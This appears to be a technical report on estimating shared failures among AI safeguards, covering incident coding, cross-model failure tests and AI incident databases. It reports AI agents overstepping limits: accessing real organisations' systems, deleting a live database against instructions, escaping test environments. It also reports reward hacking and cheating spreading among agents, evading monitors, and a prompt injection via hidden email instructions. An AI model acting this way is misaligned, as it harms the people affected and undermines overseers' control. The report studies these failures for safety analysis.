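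The analysis is theoretical and presented as exploratory. Some table entries are inconsistent with the text. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not susceptible to deception or collusion, but the text treats both as possible. The table also doesn't show how often shared failure modes occur, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from it.

It is more useful as a first draft of a cause list, if each entry is paired with something an analyst can observe. "Sudden growth in capability" could apply when a model does something that a safeguard's designers had assumed it could not do. Pretended alignment is harder to identify, because analysts would have to infer it from internal evidence that is often weak. High cost belongs under missing safeguards, as a reason a developer left one out.

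None of the seven entries covers a wrong network setting. For ordinary faults of this kind, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a better starting point. They trace an incident through three types of factor:

- System factors come from development: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
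- Contextual factors come from the situation: the task, the tools and the information the agent receives.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that it thinks like a person.

In Anthropic's incidents, the open connection and the false statement that there was no internet access were contextual factors. Misreading evidence that the targets were real was an error of understanding, and whatever in training produced that tendency was a system factor. All three can contribute to the same incident, so a database that accepts only one cause, as the US nuclear database does, would lose information.

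The framework explains one incident at a time. It has no separate entry for the coupling factor, which is what exposed other components to the same cause, so a pooled database would have to add one.

### The logs an analyst would need

Identifying each type of factor requires different evidence. For system factors, Ezell and colleagues want the developer's instructions, documentation and a log of changes to the model and its software. For contextual factors, they want the user's requests, outside material such as web pages, and details of each tool, including its version, errors and state before and after use. The model's written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step help identify all three types.

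Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include the exact model version, basic tool information and redacted logs. Developers would keep the full logs for investigators, who might also need access to the model to reconstruct an event.

Public information is often not enough to identify the cause of a failure. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Without Copilot's logs, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether it had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

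Developers also have to keep logs long enough to examine incidents found months later. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years after a detected violation, and some customers could arrange for no storage. Anthropic was able to find its January incident in August because it generally keeps records of its tests. An equally old incident in ordinary use might have left no logs to examine.

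Even complete logs can mislead an analyst about the cause of an incident. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models' reasoning described the targets as simulated. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless, and it acknowledged relying too heavily on what the models had written. Analysts should therefore treat written reasoning as one piece of evidence about a cause and record a confidence rating.

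### A minimum record

The following draft has thirteen fields. The last column applies it to the incidents in Irregular's environment.

| Field | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event and linked reports | One event, linked to accounts by Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Irregular |
| Models and versions | Four Claude models; others only partly disclosed |
| Component group and size | Isolation of each customer's tests; at least three |
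| State of each safeguard, including "switched off" and "absent" | Isolation failed; Anthropic's misuse classifiers switched off |
| Start and discovery | By January 2026; July 2026 |
| Last successful check | Unknown |
| Root causes, each with a confidence rating | Isolation not configured, high; reckless model behaviour, medium |
| Coupling factors | Same contractor; in some cases, same scenario |
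| Confidence in a shared cause | High |
| Means of detection | Anthropic's review of old test runs |
| Outcome | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems |
| Correction, and which failures it would have prevented | Closing the connection; probably all |
| Logs kept, and for how long | Anthropic's test records; others unknown |

Developers would also have to regularly report each group's exposure and number of independent failures, even if nothing failed. Unknown entries should be recorded as unknown, instead of defaulting to a shared cause as they do under the nuclear rules.

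### Who should code it, and how to measure agreement

The developer has to write the first version because it has the logs. But it also has an interest in the result, as do contractors and testers, which the dispute over Kimi K3 shows. Two outside analysts should therefore each code every event without seeing the other's codes or the developer's, and then discuss their differences.

Giving outsiders this kind of access has some precedent. METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI has engaged METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, and UK AISI also intends to work with METR. A single organisation reading several developers' evidence would code incidents more consistently, but any blind spot it had would affect every record.

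The percentage of events on which two coders agree is a poor measure, because most events will probably have no shared cause and the coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two analysts code 100 events. Both find a shared cause in 8 and none in 84, and each finds one in 4 events where the other does not, so they agree on 92 per cent. Each found a shared cause in 12 per cent of events, so the share of agreement expected by chance is 0.12² + 0.88², or about 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

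For ratings such as high, medium and low, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between high and low more than one between high and medium. Analysts should also calculate the alpha factor separately from each coder's records. In the example, each coder reports 12 shared events, so the two might get the same alpha factor even though they agree on only 8 of those events.

With only a few real incidents a year, kappa would be very uncertain. Coders could practise on a larger set of invented or historical cases first, much as ICDE's members do with a new guideline. Good agreement would show only that the coders apply the rules in the same way. They could still all be wrong about the cause.

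## Tests of whether models from different developers fail together

Even when analysts agree on what caused an incident, they may not know how many other models would have failed in the same situation. Controlled tests help answer this by giving every model the same tasks. Analysts then know which tasks each model faced and can count joint failures instead of inferring them from written reports. The tests also capture independent failures that developers have little reason to record.

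### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether programs written by different people fail together. They were interested in N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and accepting the majority's answer. This makes a system much more reliable only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

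Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99 per cent of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many.

The published counts are complete enough to calculate alpha factors without any subjective weights:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests | Alpha factor |
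| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15,206 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 551 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.015 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | 0.007 |

About a fifth of program failures were on tests that at least one other program also failed. No more than eight programs failed any one test.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Programs that share a mistake can therefore still fail mostly on different tests.

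Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a classic model of this effect to AI. Let a and b be the probabilities that two models fail on a given task. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that both fail is

E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

If two models fail independently of each other on any given task, their joint failure rate over a set of tasks is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across tasks. The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two models each fail 82 per cent of the time on ten hard tasks and 2 per cent of the time on ninety easy ones. Each fails 10 per cent of the time overall, and multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of 1 per cent. The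 actual rate is 6.8 per cent, because both models' failures are concentrated on the same ten tasks.

An excess of joint failures therefore doesn't prove that two developers used the same data or methods, but it still matters for a risk estimate, whatever its cause.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. The later experiments with AI suggest the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's experiment.

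### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding-agent systems. Each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on a million more.

Twenty-seven of these programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the tests, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently. That looks better than the tenfold excess in 1986.

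The comparison is misleading, because it ignores how many programs failed on each test. A majority vote among three programs is a better measure:

| | Average failures of one program | Average failures of three programs voting | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, 1986 | 702 | 37 | 19 times |
| AI agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

The figures are per million tests, and those for the students are calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts. If the agents' programs had failed independently, their trios would have averaged only about 0.3 failures. Much of the trios' actual improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

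Most of the joint failures came from one geometrical mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using a different programming language didn't help. Each language had 419 joint failures, out of 429 in total, so programs in different languages must have failed on almost the same tests. Using a different agent system didn't reliably help either. Of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

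Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful, since 68 per cent of the possible trios had no failures, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. This seems fair if nobody knows in advance which program is best. In hindsight, any single program from OpenAI's Codex would have worked better, because none of them failed.

The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

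Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems from programming contests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, the expected number is two. On average, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The figure rose to 72 per cent for unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed number.

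Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made little difference. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 0.97, was slightly less reliable than its better member alone, at 0.98.

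Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed for the same reason. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. An analyst who looked only at which tests failed would have underestimated how much the programs had in common.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

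In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) covered many more models by using existing results. One public leaderboard provided the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and another, Helm, provided the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

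Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where agreement rose by about 14 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A developer that uses one model to check another faces the same problem.

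These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (the joint failure rate). A monitor that only approves or blocks an action can be wrong about it in only one way, so two monitors that miss the same harmful action have necessarily made the same mistake.

The random baseline is also too low if one wrong answer is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Some excess agreement remained after this correction.

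The researchers also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which depends on how many patterns the answers share. They then compared this measure with the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. The corrected agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. It was almost the same for pairs whose answers were most similar in meaning and pairs whose answers were least similar in meaning.

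After controlling for ability and meaning, the average rank correlation between pattern differences and shared mistakes was −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Developers could use the method to choose promising pairs of models, but would still need to test them for joint failures.

It is unclear whether better models fail together more often. Kim and colleagues found that they do, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from one another. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right. Developers should not assume that progress will eliminate shared failures or make them worse.

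### Forecasts and training methods

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

Some questions dated back to 2019, so the models could have learned the outcomes in training. To check for this, Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had learned.

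Both models' errors also include the same outcome, which by itself raises the correlation between them. Two forecasters who always say 50 per cent have perfectly correlated errors, although they may have nothing in common except a lack of information. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore probably overstate how similar the models' biases are.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models from different developers on questions designed around popular misconceptions, and measured how correlated their patterns of right and wrong answers were. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

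They also found evidence that preference optimisation, a common training method, acts as a coupling factor. It trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. This step raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. These correlations are between copies of the same model, so they don't show that the method also makes different developers' models fail together.

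### The effective number of independent models

Begin and colleagues convert these correlations into an effective number of independent models:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent models whose average would be as precise as the average of these N models. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N because the errors partly cancel out, and correlated errors cancel less.

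For five models, the result is 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, if r is 0.2. If r is 0.8, it is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more models soon stops helping:

| Number of models | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it can't be used to calculate how often every safeguard fails. For two safeguards with the same failure probability Q, the probability that both fail is

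Q² + rQ(1 − Q)

If Q is 0.01 and r is 0.2, the probability that both models fail is about 0.0021, or 21 times what it would be if they failed independently. When failures are rare, r is almost equal to the pair's beta factor.

For five safeguards, r doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose again that Q is 0.01 and r is 0.2 for every pair. If one shared cause always disables all five, they all fail about once in 500 demands. If each pair instead has its own shared cause that doesn't affect the other three, all five fail less than once in a million demands. Alpha factors would distinguish these cases, so researchers who test several models should publish how many models failed on each task as well as the average correlation.

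### Very different rates of cheating

Models from different developers also behave very differently. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using.

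Some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
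| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These large differences show that some models are more prone to cheating than others, and they make a single industry-wide rate of cheating almost meaningless. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate.

Despite these differences, the models may still cheat for the same reason, because the same weakness can affect one model more than another. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs contained the same error in handling three points on a straight line. It made one program fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

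The correlation between two models' cheating can be low even when one model would never catch the other. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash could be such a pair. If they cheat independently, both cheat on about 0.5 per cent of tasks. If Gemini cheats on every task where Astra does, the figure is 0.8 per cent. Even then, the correlation would be only 0.07, because Gemini cheats so often on tasks where Astra doesn't.

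Equal failure rates don't show whether models fail in the same scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but they might have cheated in the same scenarios or in different ones. To find out, analysts would need each model's results for each scenario, with enough repeated runs to distinguish a shared weakness from chance.

Testing agents alone can also miss causes of failure that arise when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six advanced models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A low rate of cheating when agents are tested alone is therefore weak evidence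 that they will behave well in a group.

### Using test results in an incident model

Test results can provide a prior for dependence between models, which analysts could later update with incident data. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different developers' models, which is the closest available measurement to a beta factor for two AI checkers. They tested small models on one kind of question, so the prior should be wide. It should also depend on the pair of checkers, because tests consistently show more dependence between copies of one model than between different models, and Yang found almost none between an AI reviewer and a filter made of fixed rules.

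These results can't show how often models fail in use, partly because researchers choose tasks that reveal differences. Nogueira and colleagues discarded 1,166 problems because they were too easy or too hard. That makes sense for studying dependence, but the remaining problems don't represent a programmer's normal work. An attacker would choose different tasks again, and might search for one that every model fails.

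Even with realistic tests, working out how often a system will fail in use requires an estimate of how often the tested situations occur. Knight and Leveson calculated that their million tests represented about twenty years of operation, assuming that the radar detected something unusual every ten minutes. If it did so only once a day, the tests would represent more than 2,700 years, and the same failure rate per test would mean 144 times fewer failures per year.

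Tests are least informative about very reliable safeguards. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, they will fail together about once in a million demands. But 10,000 tests without a joint failure would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a joint failure rate as high as about 300 in a million. Those tests alone would not justify multiplying the two failure rates.

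## What existing AI incident databases record and what they lack

Analysts need incident records as well as tests to estimate how often safeguards fail in real use. Several organisations publish databases of AI incidents, some with thousands of entries. None records enough to calculate an alpha factor, mainly because the databases collect failures that became public and miss most others.

### Five public databases

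McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 because aviation and nuclear power learned systematically from their failures, while AI companies had no shared record of theirs (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to add it.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its entries from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models process about 1,000 AI-related news events a day to identify incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm.

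AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a hand-compiled list of incidents that also covers disputes, such as one over Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. The newest of the five, the Agent Incident Registry, covers failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents and autonomous machines.

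| Database | Source | What one entry covers | Main fields | Size | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly news | A harm or near harm, with all reports about it | Date, developer, deployer, harmed parties; causes optional | ID numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) | Help developers avoid repeating failures |
| OECD monitor | News | An incident or hazard, with the articles about it | Harm type, severity, people affected, country, industry | About 17,000 (September 2026) | Give policymakers evidence about risks |
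| AIAAIC | Public sources | An incident or controversy | System, purpose, sector, country, issues, harms | 905 (May 2024) | Document incidents and controversies |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | An incident from that database | Intent, timing, type of risk, severity | No incidents of its own | Show patterns in causes and harms |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | An event, campaign or vulnerability | What acted, trigger, safeguards, harm | 487 (September 2026) | Help researchers design safety tests |

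An analyst can't simply add these totals together, because the databases overlap. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. They also found that the two databases shared only six fields: ID, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Matching entries on these fields might remove duplicates but would reveal little about why the systems failed.

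Most entries also have little to do with layered safeguards. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into broad themes. Scams and impersonation account for 27, and agents and cybersecurity for only 11. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 2 per cent of incidents happened before deployment, which suggests that failures in developers' own tests seldom reached the database.

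### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a safety analyst would want. A search of security advisories, court records, news, research papers and other incident databases found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The registry includes only events with a retrievable source and a quoted passage that supports them.

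Each record states whether harm occurred or was only shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry codes this as realised harm. It codes the hidden email instructions that could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal confidential data as a demonstration, because there was no evidence that they had harmed a customer.

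Whether a record involves realised harm depends mostly on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. But one security research website was the main source for 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent. The share therefore depends heavily on which websites the researchers read.

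More detailed comparisons can mislead too. Among the same 336 records, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about systems that needed a person's approval before acting. This gap is weak evidence that human approval prevents harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Of the 25 records on systems with human approval, 23 are vulnerability disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. More than half the records on fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures in real use.

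Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each group had the same mix of records, and got 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents and 41 per cent for systems with human approval. These figures are still shaky because hardly any of the records on systems with human approval come from real use.

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from the registry because its records are a selection of public disclosures, not a sample of deployed systems, and nobody knows how many times the agents ran without failing. Companies that disclose more also appear to fail more. The registry has fields for safeguards, but Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and in 390 of the 487 records the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked.

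The researchers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. An alarming failure rate could help sell those products, which makes their refusal to publish one more credible. The coding is less certain because the second person who reviewed each record could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of how often two independent coders would agree.

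### How collection affects the counts

An incident reaches a news-based database only if somebody notices it, a journalist reports it and an editor or software finds the report. Each step favours visible harm. If a monitor blocks an agent's attempt to steal data, journalists usually have nothing to report. AIAAIC's definition also requires that an incident "becomes public".

The number of incidents recorded also depends on where people search. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and then searched local media for earlier cases. The search found incidents that international media had mostly ignored, but Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

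The same warning applies to trends in reported incidents. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, according to figures cited by Booth (2026) in *TIME*. On the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, because reports can increase while other AI news grows faster. Neither figure measures whether a typical AI system has become more or less likely to fail.

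The OECD's monitor also includes many entries in which nothing failed. Of eight entries listed for 14 September 2026, three only reported warnings from China's security minister, the UN's human rights chief and a group of scientists. Another concerned how Iowa would spend money from a legal settlement with Meta. These entries belong in a record of public debate about AI, but an analyst who counted them as failures would get a meaningless failure rate.

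Duplicates inflate the counts further. The monitor adds articles to an existing entry for up to four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate entries. For 12 September, it has two entries, under different titles, for the call by Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives to slow down AI development. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates that would have inflated the number of records by 24 per cent.

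Even after duplicates are removed, a database needs a rule for what counts as one event. In the AI Incident Database, one incident covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Another covers Waymo cars that entered closed construction zones in two states. But two similar crashes in Chicago are listed as separate incidents. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot hit a bus shelter, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from a different company, Coco, hit another bus shelter. If both robots failed to detect glass, a reliability analyst might treat the crashes as one cross-developer failure.

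Shared vendors cause the same problem. If a database has a separate entry for each customer affected by Irregular's open internet connection, one fault that affected three customers looks like three separate failures. A single entry counts the event correctly but may hide how many customers the fault affected.

Omitting single failures makes an alpha factor too high, while splitting a shared failure into several incidents makes it too low. An analyst can't assume that these distortions cancel out.

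### What an alpha factor would need

The table shows whether each database records the information an analyst needs to calculate an alpha factor and turn it into a probability. "No" means the database does not record it systematically, although individual descriptions may contain it.

| Requirement | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
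| Exposure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Group size | No | No | No | No | No |
| Single failures that another safeguard caught | A few near harms | A few hazards | Only if they became public | A few near harms | A few near misses |
| State of each safeguard | No | No | No | No | Sometimes; outcome unknown in 80% of records |
| Root cause | Optional | No | No | Broad categories | Trigger and mechanism |
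| Coupling factor | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Completeness | No | No | No | No | No |

The row on root causes is the most promising. The AI Incident Database has an optional scheme for the technical causes of failures, and the registry requires a code for the mechanism of each failure within the scheme's scope. But the quality of the sources limits the quality of the codes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that public aviation databases are based on extensive investigations by specialist teams. A journalist who reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice usually has no access to the logs or the model.

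The registry has two codes that come close to a coupling factor. One is for failures that spread to other agents or systems, and the other is for compromised components that a developer got from someone else. These codes can help an analyst find likely shared failures. They don't identify the other agents or developers that had the same weakness but were not harmed, so the total number that shared it remains unknown.

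Completeness is the hardest requirement for a public database to meet. An editor who depends on news reports can't give the formal assurance of completeness that ICDE requires from each country. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably contains only a subset of incidents. If a developer has no entries for a year, its safeguards may have worked well, or nobody outside the company may have heard about the failures.

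### Public and internal records

Developers' own records are far larger. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. In these incidents, models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around guardrails, escaping test environments or trying to avoid monitors. Many of the incidents were not yet public, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

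Even 20,000 incidents would be about forty times the number of records in the Agent Incident Registry, but this ratio doesn't show what share of failures is in the public record. An internal incident may be a single step in one test run, while one registry record can cover an entire campaign of attacks. Some internal incidents also come from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave.

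The internal records differ from public ones in two ways that matter more than how many records there are. They include unsuccessful attempts to get past guardrails, which public databases miss, and the companies know roughly how many tests they ran. Mills reports that Anthropic and other developers each carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

Dividing the tens of thousands of incidents by the hundreds of thousands of runs would still be wrong, because some of the incidents happened in real use, where the number of runs is different and probably much larger. Even a rate with a proper denominator depends on the type of test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of one experiment, but the model could not complete the task without escaping, so the figure applies only to that unusual situation.

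To calculate an alpha factor, a developer would also need to know which safeguards failed in each incident and which one stopped the model. Mills doesn't report whether the companies record this. If they do, they may already have records of the single failures that the public databases lack. Whether they would share those records depends mostly on legal risk and competition.

### Uses that don't need a denominator

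Public databases are valuable for other purposes, such as accountability. The AI Incident Database names the companies that developed and deployed a system and the people it allegedly harmed, and it keeps the original reports together. Someone who was wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match can use it to find similar cases, even if nobody knows how many matches were correct.

Developers can also use past cases to plan. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database published a case study on matching past incidents to an organisation's planned uses of AI. A company that wants to give an agent access to its production systems could learn from the Replit case without knowing how often such agents delete databases. It could restrict the agent's access and keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

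Databases can also reveal kinds of failure that tests have missed. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every test hides an attacker's instructions in the information an agent receives from a tool. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands, so a developer that relied only on InjecAgent would not test for these.

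One well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure is possible. Nuclear analysts can use ICDE's cross-component events in the same way.

The OECD's monitor can be useful even as a record of media coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and examines how each theme's share of coverage changes. This avoids mistaking news reports for a failure rate, and it can show policymakers which risks are getting less attention than before.

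### Proposed standards for incident reports

As of July 2025, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The OECD has proposed a common form that governments and databases could use. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, compared 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They chose 29, of which seven are mandatory:

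- title
- description
- how the AI system was related to the incident
- information about the person reporting it
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the developer, and the name and version of the AI system are all optional. This makes it easier for the public to report an incident, but an analyst would need all of these details to identify duplicates and find failures that affected several developers.

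The form would help identify root causes. A person reporting one of Irregular's incidents could select "human error", which includes incorrect configuration. The form also has optional questions about whether the incident was linked to the model, its training data or interactions between several AI systems, which could provide clues about coupling factors. But it has no separate field for a shared contractor or for the safeguards that failed or worked, so these would have to go in the description.

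The form's closest measure of exposure is an optional question about how widely the system is used, with answers from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment". These categories are too broad to serve as the denominator of an incident rate, because two chatbots could both be in widespread deployment even if one handled a thousand times as many requests as the other.

Two standards bodies are building on this framework. One of them, the European organisation ETSI, published a data format in March 2026 that closely follows the OECD's criteria. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) also proposes a decentralised system through which organisations can make their records known to others. This would make databases easier to combine, although most of the format's fields are optional.

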